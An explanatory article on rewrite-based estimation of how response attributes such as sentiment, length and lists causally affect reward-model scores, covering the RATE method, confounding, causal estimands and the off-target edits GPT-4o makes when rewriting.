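# Using language-model rewrites to estimate how response attributes affect reward

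## What is a rewrite-based estimate, and why not simply compare scores?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to measure how good the response is. Developers use these scores in place of human judgments to train chatbots, choose the best of several drafts, or grade finished systems. Even the people who built a reward model are often unsure which qualities of a response raise its score.

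A rewrite-based estimate is one way to measure how a property of a response, such as its length or tone, affects its reward. The analyst has a language model rewrite the response to change that property while keeping everything else the same, then scores both versions and averages the difference over many responses. *RATE* (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator), by Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), gave the approach its present form.

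### Scores learned from choices

Reward models exist because training a chatbot on human approval takes many judgements, which are slow and expensive to collect from people. People are also inconsistent when they score text numerically. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, describes the usual solution to both problems. People say only which of two outputs is better, and a model is trained to predict rewards that agree with their answers. The model then supplies most of the judgements.

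The link between choices and scores is a formula that *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) traces to Bradley and Terry in 1952. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_c$ for the response the person chose, $y_r$ for the one they rejected, and $R$ for the reward model. The probability of that choice is

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(R(x,y_c) - R(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

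Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives that this is equivalent to minimising $-\log \sigma(R(x,y_c) - R(x,y_r))$, averaged over the pairs. Equal scores mean that a person is equally likely to pick either response. A gap of 1 means a 73% chance that a person picks the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 2 means an 88% chance.

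The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding ten to every score changes nothing and the zero point can be chosen freely. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's researchers shifted their reward model so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero. A single score therefore means little on its own, and raw scores can't be compared across models. In the samples that Reber and colleagues print, film reviews score between about −8 and −5 under one open reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, and between about 0.03 and 0.11 under another, ArmoRM.

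The training data also don't record why the person chose one whole response over another. If the correct answers in the training pairs were mostly the longer ones, a rule that favours correct answers and a rule that favours long answers would fit the recorded choices about equally well, and the network may have learned either rule or a mixture of the two. This matters to users of the reward model because a chatbot trained on its scores will tend to drift towards whatever raises them.

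An *attribute* is the property whose effect the analyst wants to measure. Reber and colleagues write it as $W$, with $W = 1$ if the response has it and $W = 0$ if not. A property like length is therefore reduced to two values, longer and shorter. Whether a response has the attribute can depend on the prompt. For example, a recipe is helpful if the prompt asks about cooking but not if it asks about history.

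### The naive comparison

The obvious test needs no rewriting at all. Take a set of responses, label each one for $W$, and subtract one mean score from the other:

$$\hat{\tau}_{\text{naive}} = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,w^i=1} R(x^i,y^i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,w^i=0} R(x^i,y^i),$$

with $n_1$ counting the responses that have the attribute and $n_0$ those that lack it. As the data grow, this settles on $\mathbb{E}[R \mid W=1] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid W=0]$. That quantity describes which responses happen to score well in this particular dataset. It is not, in general, the effect of $W$.

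Reber and colleagues give the example of film reviews in which the negative ones also contain more typos. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a reward model gives 6 to any review without typos and 4 to any review with them, regardless of sentiment.

| | Clean reviews (score 6) | Reviews with typos (score 4) | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive ($W=1$) | 90 | 10 | 5.8 |
| Negative ($W=0$) | 40 | 60 | 4.8 |

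The naive comparison gives 5.8 − 4.8 = 1.0. On the Bradley-Terry scale, that is a 73% preference for positive reviews, even though the model's scores don't depend on sentiment. The whole gap comes from spelling. Typos occur in 60% of the negative reviews and 10% of the positive ones, and this difference of 50 percentage points times a penalty of 2 equals 1. Using 200,000 reviews in the same proportions would narrow the error bar but still give 1.0.

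This is *confounding*. The attribute is correlated with something else that affects the score, perhaps because annoyed viewers type carelessly, and the analyst credits the attribute with the effect of both. Confounding can also hide a real effect. If the typos were mostly in the positive reviews, in the same proportions, the naive difference would be zero even for a model that adds a point for positivity.

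If typos were the only problem, the analyst could easily remove the spurious effect by comparing positive and negative reviews within each column of the table, 6 against 6 and 4 against 4. But the analyst has to think of typos and label them, and do the same for formatting, vocabulary, politeness and anything else that might affect the score. Nobody has a complete list of a text's properties, and each added property splits the data into smaller groups until some have no reviews to compare.

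### Changing one thing in a text

With rewriting, the analyst creates a positive review that matches a given negative one in every other respect, instead of searching the data for one. Ideally, the rewrite would be the *counterfactual response*, which is the response as it would read if only the attribute differed. If every review had a counterfactual response, any typos would appear in both versions and their effect would cancel out, even if nobody had listed them. In the invented data, a sloppy negative review would be compared with an equally sloppy positive one, 4 against 4.

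We can't obtain true counterfactual responses, so a language model, the *rewriter*, approximates them. Reber and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a short instruction to make the response positive (or negative, or longer) and "change *nothing* else". Here are two of the IMDB film reviews they used, rewritten from negative to positive, with ArmoRM's score for each version.

| Original ($W=0$) | Rewrite ($W=1$) | Score before | Score after |
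|---|---|---|---|
| "It was without a doubt the worst movie…" | "It was without a doubt the best movie…" | 0.0876 | 0.0785 |
| "This movie is ridiculous. Anyone saying the acting is great…" | "This movie is amazing. Anyone saying the acting is terrible…" | 0.0759 | 0.0852 |

The second rewrite is rather good. GPT-4o changed the adjective in the first sentence and also reversed the opinion of the people the reviewer is arguing with, so the reviewer still disagrees with them. The first rewrite contradicts itself. The reviewer begins by explaining that, being a kind person, they gave the film a 2 instead of a 1. GPT-4o left this sentence alone, as instructed, so the review now gives a 2 to a film it calls the best of movies. Its score went down. The contradiction may have lowered the ArmoRM score, with sentiment having little effect, but we can't tell from a single pair. The two differences,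 −0.0091 and +0.0092, nearly cancel, which illustrates why the estimate has to be an average over many pairs. This average is meant to recover what the causal-inference literature calls an average treatment effect.

The wording of the instruction also matters. Reber and colleagues point out that asking a model to make a response "more helpful" is different from asking it to make the response "more helpful, with additional relevant information", so the two instructions in effect define different attributes. They advise reading the output, adjusting the instruction and trying again until the rewrites change what the analyst had in mind.

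Rewrite-based estimates differ from *counterfactual explanations*, which *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed for people affected by automated decisions. In the paper's example, a lender rejected a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted them at £45,000. The analyst starts with the desired outcome, an approved loan, and looks for the smallest change to the applicant's data that produces it. In a rewrite-based estimate, the analyst chooses the change first and measures its effect on reward, which may well be zero. The estimate also describes how a reward model behaves across a set of responses, whereas the loan explanation concerns one applicant.

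### Forerunners

Researchers edited texts to isolate one attribute before language models could do the editing. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to turn negative film reviews positive and positive ones negative "without making any gratuitous changes". Each review took about five minutes and cost 65 cents. The researchers wanted better training data, not a measurement, but the edits also exposed confounding. A small neural classifier trained on the original reviews correctly classified 79.3% of the originals but only 55.7% of the revised reviews, so it had been relying heavily on things that accompany sentiment, such as the film's genre. When two workers revised the same review, the places they edited overlapped by only about a quarter. Even careful human editors produce different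 texts, so a response can have more than one counterfactual version.

In *CausaLM*, Feder, Oved and colleagues (2020) measured how much a concept, such as the mention of a particular politician, changes a classifier's output. They judged that generating counterfactual text was still intractable in most cases, so they worked on the classifier's internal representation of the text instead. They trained a second copy of the underlying language model to remove the concept from its representation while keeping other concepts they had specified in advance, then compared the classifier's outputs under the two copies. This method needs no counterfactual text, but it requires an extra round of training for each concept and access to the classifier's internals.

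*Polyjuice* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) then automated the rewriting by fine-tuning GPT-2, an early language model, on pairs of similar sentences, with control codes that specify the kind of edit. For example, the negation code turns "It is great for kids" into "It is not great for kids". Crowd workers rated between 76% and 86% of the rewrites as fluent, depending on the dataset. However, the codes control grammar and wording, and there is none for an attribute such as helpfulness.

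Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, prompted a large language model to change one concept in a text while holding a list of confounding concepts fixed, and took the change in a classifier's output as the effect of the concept. They also proved that explanations built on approximate counterfactuals rank concepts in the order of their true effects, whereas any method that uses only the observed data ranks them wrongly in at least one possible case. The proof relies on the classifier's expected output being the same on the approximate counterfactual as under the real intervention. If the rewriter habitually makes other changes that the classifier responds to, this equality fails and the guarantee no longer holds.

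Reber and colleagues released RATE as a preprint in October 2024 and published it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025. RATE applies prompted rewriting to reward models and drops the list of confounders. It also proposes a correction for the rewriter's errors, which Gat and colleagues had not attempted. Cost was no longer much of an obstacle by then, as rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice each cost roughly $60, or about a tenth of a cent per rewrite.

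### What the rewriter does unasked

Reber and colleagues observed that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whichever attribute they had asked it to change. These corrections bring back the confounder that rewriting was supposed to remove.

Suppose the rewriter flips the sentiment of all 200 invented reviews and also tidies the spelling. The 60 sloppy negative reviews become clean positive ones, and each pair shows a gain of 2 for positivity. The 10 sloppy positive reviews become clean negative ones, and each pair shows a loss of 2. The other 130 pairs show no difference. The average estimated effect of positivity is (60 × 2 − 10 × 2) / 200 = 0.5, although its true effect is zero.

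In this example, the rewrite has halved the error of the naive comparison. More reviews will not reduce the remaining error, and a stricter instruction may not either, since GPT-4o was already told to change nothing else. RATE corrects for the rewriter's habits by having it rewrite its own rewrite, so that both texts in each pair have had their spelling tidied.

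## Which causal effect is being estimated?

Even with a perfect rewriter, the analyst must choose which effect to estimate. "The effect of lists on reward" could be an average over every response in a dataset, or only over responses that already contain lists. It could also mean the effect of the list formatting alone, or of the formatting together with the extra detail that lists tend to bring. These choices can give effects with opposite signs. The chosen quantity is the *estimand*, and RATE is one method of estimating it.

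### Two versions of one response

Statisticians define a causal effect as a difference between *potential outcomes*. A patient would have one outcome if she took a drug and another if she didn't, and the drug's effect on her is the difference between the two. She can only do one or the other, so nobody can observe the effect for a single patient.

Reber and colleagues carry this idea over to text. For a prompt $X$, write $Y(1)$ for the response with the attribute and $Y(0)$ for the same response without it. Each is the counterfactual response of the other. The effect of the attribute on the reward for this one response is

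$$R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0)).$$

The potential outcomes here are texts, and the reward model assigns each one a score. This problem is easier than the patient's in one respect, because an analyst can score as many versions as they like without one score affecting the next. But the dataset contains only one of the two texts, so somebody has to write the other.

### Three averages

Averaging the effect over all responses gives the average treatment effect (ATE). The average treatment effect on the treated (ATT) covers only the responses that have the attribute in the dataset, and the average treatment effect on the untreated (ATU) covers only those that lack it:

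$$\begin{aligned}
\text{ATE} &= \mathbb{E}[R(X,Y(1)) - R(X,Y(0))]\\
\text{ATT} &= \mathbb{E}[R(X,Y(1)) - R(X,Y(0)) \mid W=1]\\
\text{ATU} &= \mathbb{E}[R(X,Y(1)) - R(X,Y(0)) \mid W=0]
\end{aligned}$$

Here are six invented responses, with the score each would get as a list and as plain prose.

| Prompt | Form in the dataset | Score as list | Score as prose | Effect of list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
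| How do I change a bicycle tyre? | List | 7 | 4 | +3 |
| What should I pack for camping? | List | 6 | 4 | +2 |
| How do these phone plans compare? | List | 5 | 4 | +1 |
| Why is the sky blue? | Prose | 5 | 6 | −1 |
| Help me write to a grieving friend. | Prose | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| What can I cook cheaply this week? | Prose | 5 | 4 | +1 |

The ATT is 2, the ATU is −1 and the ATE is 0.5. The naive comparison gives 6 − 5 = 1, which matches none of them. It is one point below the ATT because the three list responses would have averaged 4 if written as prose, whereas the three prose responses average 5.

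If a developer worries that a chatbot trained on these scores will start putting lists into plain answers, the relevant number is the ATU. Its value of −1 suggests that adding lists lowers the score on average, although the cooking answer would gain a point. A developer who wants to remove lists because a voice assistant will read the answers aloud needs the ATT, which shows that removing them lowers the score by 2 points on average. The ATE compares a chatbot that always uses lists with one that never does. Its value of 0.5 looks like a mild preference for lists, which doesn't describe the answers with lists or the answers without them well.

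The ATE is the average of the ATT and the ATU, weighted by the shares of responses with and without the attribute. It therefore depends on how common the attribute is. If 90% of the responses had lists, and the ATT and ATU stayed at 2 and −1, the ATE would be 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.7.

In the table, the effects differ because whoever wrote the responses used lists mostly where lists suit the question. The same happens when people choose their own treatments. In *Demystifying causal inference estimands*, Heiss (2024) gives an example of eight invented people for whom the ATT is 8.75 and the ATU is 1.25, and suggests that those who signed up somehow knew the treatment would help them. The ATE is 5, but a naive comparison of treated and untreated people gives −1.25, which has the wrong sign.

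Reber and colleagues warn that there is no reason to expect the three quantities to agree. They compare the asymmetry to one in human preferences, citing Kahneman and Tversky's work on how people weigh gains and losses. The comparison is loose, because a person may mind losing something more than they would have enjoyed gaining it, while a reward model that scores one response at a time has no information about which version came first. Going from prose to a list therefore changes the score by exactly as much as going back. With such a model, the ATT and ATU can differ only because they average over different responses.

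### The effect depends on the dataset

Removing the letter to the grieving friend from the table raises the ATU from −1 to 0 and the ATE from 0.5 to 1.2, even though the reward model is the same. Any such estimate depends on the set of prompts and responses as well as the reward model, so a figure for "the effect of lists" means little without the name of the dataset.

*Text-Transport* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2023) found that the same attributes affected human readers' judgments differently on two social media sites. Crowd workers had labelled comments from Reddit and Gab as hate speech or not. On Gab, internet slang, expressions of insight and mentions of family all made readers less likely to judge a comment hateful. None of the three had a significant effect on Reddit. These estimates include the effects of whatever else tends to accompany the attributes on each site, which may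 explain part of the difference.

It usually makes sense to use a dataset that resembles the responses the reward model will score. If the model will be used to train a chatbot, those are the chatbot's own answers to the training prompts. Training changes those answers, so an estimate made at the start may no longer apply by the end. For example, a chatbot that has learned to put lists everywhere will use them in many responses where, as with the letter, a list is a bad idea.

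### The effect depends on the instruction

A response can have many counterfactual versions, although the notation $Y(1)$ suggests only one. In the earlier example, two human editors revised the same film review in different places, and there are far more ways to change an attribute like helpfulness than to change sentiment. A rewrite can make a response more helpful by adding a worked example, cutting an irrelevant paragraph or answering a follow-up question in advance. A reward model may score the resulting responses very differently.

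Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with vague treatments. Reber and colleagues cite Miguel Hernán's 2016 article *Does water kill?* to support the view that some ambiguity in an intervention is unavoidable. Hernán's title question can't be answered without specifying how much water, and whether the person drinks or inhales it. "Does helpfulness raise reward?" is incomplete in the same way. An instruction to make a response "more helpful" lets the rewriter choose the kind of help, so the estimate averages over whatever mixture of edits that rewriter tends to make. Asking for additional relevant information narrows the mixture. If the two instructions gave effects of 0.2 and 0.9, both estimates could be correct, because they would measure the effects of different mixtures of edits.

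An analyst who watches the rewards while refining the instruction by trial and error could easily stop at the wording that gives the most striking result. Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018), in *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*, discuss this danger for social scientists who refine their coding rules on the same documents they later use to estimate effects. They recommend splitting the documents at random, by default in half, then developing the rules on one part and using the other only once, for the estimate. Likewise, an analyst using rewrites can try as many instructions as they like on one set of responses, then settle on one and estimate the effect on responses they haven't used.

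### Longer alone, or longer with what comes with it

Long responses usually contain more information than short ones. Someone who asks whether a reward model favours longer responses might want to know whether the reward rises when a response gets longer and gains nothing else, or whether the long responses that chatbots write get higher rewards than the short ones.

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael have defined both quantities. Write $V$ for everything about a prompt and response other than the attribute, and $R(w, V)$ for the reward when the attribute has the value $w$. The *natural effect*, from *Text-Transport*, lets $V$ vary along with the attribute as it does in real text:

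$$\tau_{\text{natural}} = \mathbb{E}[R(1,V) \mid W=1] - \mathbb{E}[R(0,V) \mid W=0].$$

The *isolated effect*, which Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, introduced, uses the same distribution of $V$, called $P^*$, on both sides:

$$\tau_{\text{isolated}} = \mathbb{E}_{V \sim P^*}[R(1,V) - R(0,V)].$$

The analyst chooses $P^*$. Taking $V$ from the whole dataset gives the counterpart of the ATE, and taking it only from texts that have the attribute gives the counterpart of the ATT. All three averages in the list example are therefore isolated effects, and they differ only in which texts $V$ comes from.

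Suppose a reward model gives one point for each relevant fact, regardless of length, and the long responses in a dataset contain five facts on average while the short ones contain two. The natural effect of length is 3 points. The isolated effect is 0, because repetition or padding adds no facts. If the reward model also subtracts a point from every long response, the natural effect falls to +2 and the isolated effect to −1. Two analysts could then correctly report opposite signs for the effect of length on reward, because they estimated different effects.

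For a reward model, the naive comparison estimates the natural effect. It is biased as an estimate of the isolated effect, but it is a good estimate of the difference in score between long and short responses in a given dataset. Researchers sometimes have good reason to prefer the natural effect. In *Text-Transport*, Lin and colleagues chose it because optimism nearly always comes with positive emotion, and the effect of optimism without the positive emotion is hard to interpret.

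Anyone auditing a reward model for length bias probably wants the isolated effect, since it shows whether padding alone can raise the score. It doesn't show whether a chatbot trained on the scores will become more verbose. Under the fact-counting model, a chatbot could earn more reward by adding facts, which would make its answers longer even though length itself doesn't raise the score. The natural effect doesn't reliably predict verbosity either, because training may remove the correlation between length and facts that held in the original data.

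An analyst could also take a middle course, holding the prompt fixed and letting everything else about the response vary. In the natural effect, long and short responses may come from different prompts, since some questions call for long answers. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (Wibisono and Wang, 2026) takes a similar approach to this middle course in its example of university course descriptions. Making descriptions "formal" means shifting towards the formal descriptions already in the catalogue, while adjusting for background facts such as the course's subject and level. The paper's method also searches for the feature with the largest effect, which could help an analyst who doesn't yet know which attribute to test.

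A rewrite instruction can indicate either meaning of "longer". "Make this longer without adding information" is meant to change only length, while "make this longer by adding relevant detail" deliberately changes both length and content. If the instruction is just "make this longer", the rewriter decides what the extra words will contain. Some attributes cannot be isolated at all, as a later section discusses.

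### What carries over from research on human readers

Political scientists and language researchers estimated the effects of text attributes on human readers long before anyone did so for reward models. Much of their work addresses problems that arise because each reader gives one reaction to one text. An analyst who can query a reward model at will avoids several of these problems, but not the hardest one.

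People choose what they read, and the traits that influence their choice, such as age or politics, also affect how they react. Experimenters therefore assign texts to readers at random and assume that each reader reacts only to the text they received. Neither step is necessary with a reward model, because the same model scores every text and its score depends only on the prompt and response. Any confounder must therefore be a property of the prompt or response.

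Random assignment of whole texts still doesn't isolate an attribute. In an example from Egami and colleagues, voters read biographies of political candidates, some of which mention military service. The researchers reduce each biography to a short list of attributes with a *codebook function*. They then average the effect of military service over the other attributes on the list, with weights that the analyst chooses. This requires an assumption called *sufficiency*, which they take from Fong and Grimmer. In its strong form, sufficiency means that readers react identically to any two texts with the same listed attributes. A biography that adds a dishonourable discharge violates this assumption, because the codebook records only "military service" and voters will surely notice the discharge.

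Fong and Grimmer also have a weaker version of the assumption, which allows unlisted features to affect readers. *Discovering influential text using convolutional neural networks* (2024) states it as a requirement that those features be independent of the listed ones. The film reviews with typos fail even this requirement, because typos are more common in the negative reviews. Querying the reward model more often wouldn't help, because it would only confirm the scores of the same confounded texts. Rewriting avoids the need for a complete codebook by copying the rest of the response, including features the codebook doesn't list. Instead, the analyst has to assume that the rewriter copies faithfully or that its errors cancel out.

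Other researchers work with existing text and adjust statistically for everything except the attribute. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, describe a problem with this approach. Suppose we want to know whether polite emails get faster replies. To separate politeness from topic and writing level, we need polite and rude emails that are alike in everything we adjust for, which is called *overlap*. Overlap fails if we adjust for the entire text, as we naturally would when we don't know which parts matter. The text determines whether an email is polite, so no polite email has the same text as a rude one.

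Gui and Veitch solve this problem by discarding the part of the text that reflects only the attribute. They train a language model to predict each text's outcome twice, once as if the attribute were present and once as if it were absent. They then adjust only for these two predictions, $Q(1,\text{text})$ and $Q(0,\text{text})$. The method requires that the rest of the text doesn't fully determine the attribute, that readers always perceive the attribute the writer intended, and that the text contains every common cause of the attribute and the outcome. It estimates an effect averaged over texts that have the attribute, which resembles the ATT.

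With a reward model, one of the two predictions is unnecessary, because the model can score the existing text directly. The other prediction is for a text that nobody has written. A rewriter produces that text, so the analyst can score it instead of predicting its score. Overlap then depends on what can be written, and it fails if no sensible text could have the attribute and keep everything else the same.

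Pryzant and colleagues had earlier simply averaged the difference between the two predictions. When Gui and Veitch tested this approach, they found substantial bias, and the confidence intervals almost never contained the true value. Pryzant and colleagues were mainly concerned that an analyst sees only a label inferred from the text, not what the writer intended. The writer's intent doesn't matter when the outcome is a reward model's score, because the model receives only the text. Wrong labels still matter, because they put responses in the wrong group and cause the rewriter to change them in the wrong direction.

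Researchers using methods that adjust for the rest of the text also have to choose how much of it to describe. In their paper on isolated effects, Lin and colleagues show that a richer description predicts the outcome better but also makes the attribute easier to predict, which worsens overlap. They tried several descriptions on Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs, for which a clinical trial had already measured the true difference. Every 95% confidence interval contained the true effect, but also zero. Rewriting avoids this trade-off because it doesn't require a numerical description of the rest of the text.

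Researchers who generate new texts still need to separate changes in the attribute from other variation in the text. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, credit this requirement to a 2022 survey of causal inference in language processing by Feder and colleagues. Feldman and colleagues produce their texts by amplifying one feature inside a language model as it writes. Because this is likely to disturb related features too, they call the results "quasi-counterfactuals". They then remove information about the attribute from the variables they adjust for, and use those variables to adjust for the unwanted differences. RATE deals with unwanted differences through a second rewrite, but it is also based on the premise that the generated text isn't a true counterfactual.

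Imai and Nakamura's method, as Wibisono and Wang describe it, has a generative model produce or reproduce the texts, then uses the model's internal representation of them to estimate the effect of a chosen feature. Someone with an open-weight rewriter could try this on a reward model. Reber and colleagues couldn't have done so with GPT-4o, because OpenAI doesn't give users access to the model's internals.

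### Is an attribute something one can change?

Some statisticians would object to estimating the causal effect of a text attribute at all. On a view associated with Paul Holland, it makes sense to call something a cause only if the same unit could, at least in principle, be either exposed to it or not. Zhang and Zhang (2022), in *Some Reflections on Drawing Causal Inference using Textual Data*, argue that many attributes of text fail this test. They discuss a study of whether including a theorem helps a conference paper get accepted. They write that it is nearly nonsensical to ask what would have happened to a purely empirical paper if it had proved a theorem. There are also many theorems it might have proved, and each would be a different treatment. The analyst can't hold the other words fixed either, because the abstract and conclusion would discuss the theorem.

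Zhang and Zhang suggest two ways to repair such questions. The first is to replace the attribute itself with what readers perceive, which an experimenter can often manipulate. In their example of posts on a web forum, an experimenter can't change the author's gender but can change the icon that indicates it. The second is to replace a single attribute with a bundle of attributes. The number of theorems becomes part of "mathematical rigour", and politeness includes sentiment and formal wording. The effect of a bundle resembles the natural effect, except that the analyst decides what the bundle includes.

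The objection has less force against rewriting. Zhang and Zhang note that studies of a model's sensitivity are separate from the causal questions they criticise. The timing is also clear, because the response already exists when the rewriter receives it. Everything else in the response therefore precedes the change, and the analyst can legitimately hold it fixed. The manipulation is an edit to a finished text, specified by the instruction, so nobody has to imagine how the author would have written a more helpful answer.

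This reply limits the analyst to claims about the edit that the instruction describes. Whether that edit should be called "helpfulness" is a separate question. Egami and colleagues call the match between a label and the text behind it *fidelity*, and suggest judging it by how surprised a reader would be by the text after reading the label. If most of the "more helpful" rewrites only add an apology and an offer of further assistance, the estimate may be accurate, but its label is misleading.

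The estimand is the effect of an edit that leaves the typos in place, because the instruction ruled out correcting them. The treatment therefore can't be defined as whatever the rewriter happens to do. If GPT-4o's typo corrections counted as part of the treatment, a single rewrite would already give an unbiased estimate and RATE would have nothing to correct.

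## What does a language model change besides the attribute it was asked to change?

The analyst wants to know the effect of the requested edit, but the rewriter rarely makes exactly that edit. It may also correct spelling or smooth clumsy sentences, or it may reply to the user instead of rewriting the response. Some of these changes affect the reward, and the analyst cannot directly measure by how much.

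### Making a rewrite

In the simplest procedure, the analyst gives the rewriter a response and a short instruction. When Reber and colleagues tested their instruction for changing length, GPT-4o often answered some responses that were phrased as questions, so they added an instruction to rewrite such questions instead of answering them.

The analyst also decides whether to show the rewriter the user's prompt. Reber and colleagues' notation allows for this, but the example instructions in their paper mention only the response. In one of their samples, the whole response is the word "Drama", probably a correct short answer to a question. When they asked for a more complex version, GPT-4o wrote a sentence about drama "in its myriad forms and multifaceted expressions", and the ArmoRM score fell from 0.098 to 0.068. If GPT-4o had been given the question, it might have kept the answer short.

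*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu et al., 2026) restricts the edit more tightly. The system proposes reasons why a reward model scored one response above another, for example that it answers the question before giving any context. It tests each reason by adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. A language model first checks whether each response shows the behaviour and copies up to five phrases, each at most five words long, from each response as evidence. The system drops any behaviour that doesn't distinguish the two responses. The rewriter then receives the prompt, the response and the phrases, and edits around those phrases. Its instructions forbid it to correct mistakes, add facts or improve the response in general. It should return nothing if no local edit would work.

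This anchoring suits a behaviour that occurs in a few identifiable places, such as a greeting or a closing question. Tone and complexity run through the whole text, so for removals the rewriter may edit as many passages as it needs to. He and colleagues also tell the rewriter that removing a behaviour doesn't mean expressing the opposite. A yes-or-no attribute doesn't capture this distinction, because a film review with its praise removed could be either neutral or hostile.

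### The rewrite error

Reber and colleagues define the *rewrite error* as the score of the rewrite minus the score of the true counterfactual response:

$$\epsilon_w^i = R(x^i, \mathrm{Re}(y^i, w)) - R(x^i, y^i(w)).$$

Here $\mathrm{Re}(y^i, w)$ is the text the rewriter returns when asked to set the attribute of response $i$ to $w$, and $y^i(w)$ is the true counterfactual.

In the invented film reviews from earlier, changing only the sentiment of a sloppy negative review would produce an equally sloppy positive review that scores 4. The rewriter also fixes the spelling, so its version scores 6, an error of +2. Rewrites of clean reviews have an error of 0. The mean error is therefore 1.2 for rewrites of the 100 negative reviews, 60 of which are sloppy, and 0.2 for rewrites of the 100 positive reviews, 10 of which are sloppy.

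The *single-rewrite estimator* averages the score differences between originals and rewrites. For the negative reviews, the rewrite is the positive version, so the error inflates the estimated effect of positivity to 1.2. For the positive reviews, the rewrite is the negative version, and the estimate is −0.2. Both true effects are zero. The two estimates average 0.5, the figure found earlier.

Nobody can calculate the error for a real response, because the formula requires the score of the true counterfactual, a text that doesn't exist and that the rewrite stands in for. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to rewrite responses as training data for reward models. They call ideal counterfactual texts intractable and treat their rewrites as approximations. Comparing the original with the rewrite shows what changed,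 but not how much each change contributed to the score.

### What GPT-4o changed

Reber and colleagues made their rewrites with an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and newer models may behave differently. The samples they print are still useful examples of what can go wrong.

In one experiment, GPT-4o was given film reviews with added typos and asked to change only how each review began. A review that opened "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" came back with perfect spelling, and its FsfairX score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. In a longer review, GPT-4o corrected the first sentence, which it had to reword anyway, but left the next one beginning "aMny ealry reviewers". The ArmoRM score still rose, from 0.052 to 0.062. If GPT-4o mostly corrected typos in the sentences it had to reword, a rewrite for sentiment would correct more typos than a rewrite of the opening, because sentiment is usually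 spread over more of the review.

GPT-4o also improved the prose. One answer in ELI5, a dataset of questions and answers from a Reddit forum, explains why shaking our limbs after a stretch feels good. The researchers had GPT-4o lengthen it and then shorten it.

| Version | Words | ArmoRM score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71 | 0.113 |
| Longer | 117 | 0.127 |
| Shorter again | 56 | 0.138 |

The shortest version scores highest, so something other than length must have raised the score, even though the first two rows alone might suggest that ArmoRM rewards length. In the first rewrite, GPT-4o fixed a garbled clause in which nerves resist the stretch "by opposing muscles to contract". It also turned a web link into plain text and then dropped it. Any of these changes, or the smoother wording overall, could have raised the score.

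The rewrites often changed a response's length when the researchers had asked for a different change. For example, one response in HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings of helpfulness, was just "Horse racing". When asked to make it less helpful, GPT-4o wrote a full definition of the sport. Srivastava and colleagues expect similar side effects from their own rewrites, since making an answer clearer may also make it longer or shorter.

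When asked to rewrite a response, GPT-4o sometimes answered the user instead. In one example from HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations between people and an AI assistant, the original response apologises and asks what the user means by "task rabbit". Asked to make this response more positive, GPT-4o explained that Task Rabbit is a service that connects people who need help with tasks to workers. The score from the reward model ArmoRM rose from 0.077 to 0.108, but the rewrite differs from the original mainly in answering the user, so the gain is weak evidence about the effect of sentiment.

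GPT-4o could change facts too. To make one film review start with a vowel, it turned "My girlfriend" into "An ex-girlfriend", although "A girlfriend" would have been enough. The FsfairX score stayed at −5.2, so this did not harm the estimate. He and colleagues used GPT-4o to insert suspect behaviours into responses, including stating a precise degree of uncertainty. The rewrite for that behaviour gives "roughly 80–90% confidence" in a forecast, a figure that appears nowhere in the prompt or the original. This case is more worrying because a reward model might respond to the apparent precision or to the unsupported claim.

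A language model can make strange edits when the attribute doesn't apply to the text. In one HH-RLHF example, a user asks how to fold clothes uniformly, and the assistant asks whether they should all be the same size or perfectly square. The assistant's question has no sentiment to reverse, but after two rewrites it included the phrases "annoyingly the same size" and "frustratingly square". Reber and colleagues look for such cases by hand and advise using only datasets in which the attribute applies throughout. They leave HH-RLHF out of their main comparison of reward models.

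A rewriter can also change too little. One HelpSteer response, about Jesus talking to a woman at a well, scored 0.15391 before and after each helpfulness rewrite, presumably because GPT-4o returned it unchanged. Each such response adds a zero to the average, which pulls the estimated effect towards zero.

### Rewriting there and back

If a rewriter changed only sentiment, reversing the sentiment of every response and then reversing it back would leave the distribution of reward scores unchanged. Reber and colleagues tried this on HH-RLHF with ArmoRM. The distribution after two rewrites visibly differed from the original, which they take as evidence of off-target changes. Nikolaos Ignatiadis had suggested RATE's second rewrite to them as a test of whether rewrites are true counterfactuals.

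Off-target changes probably don't account for the whole shift. One HH-RLHF response calls bouillabaisse a "great example" of a seafood soup, but it is labelled as having negative sentiment. GPT-4o's positive rewrite called the soup "wonderful", and its rewrite back to negative called it "disappointing". The original scored 0.100, the first rewrite 0.102 and the second 0.051. The second rewrite followed the instruction, but the original had never been negative. With many neutral or mislabelled responses in the data, even a perfect rewriter would fail this test.

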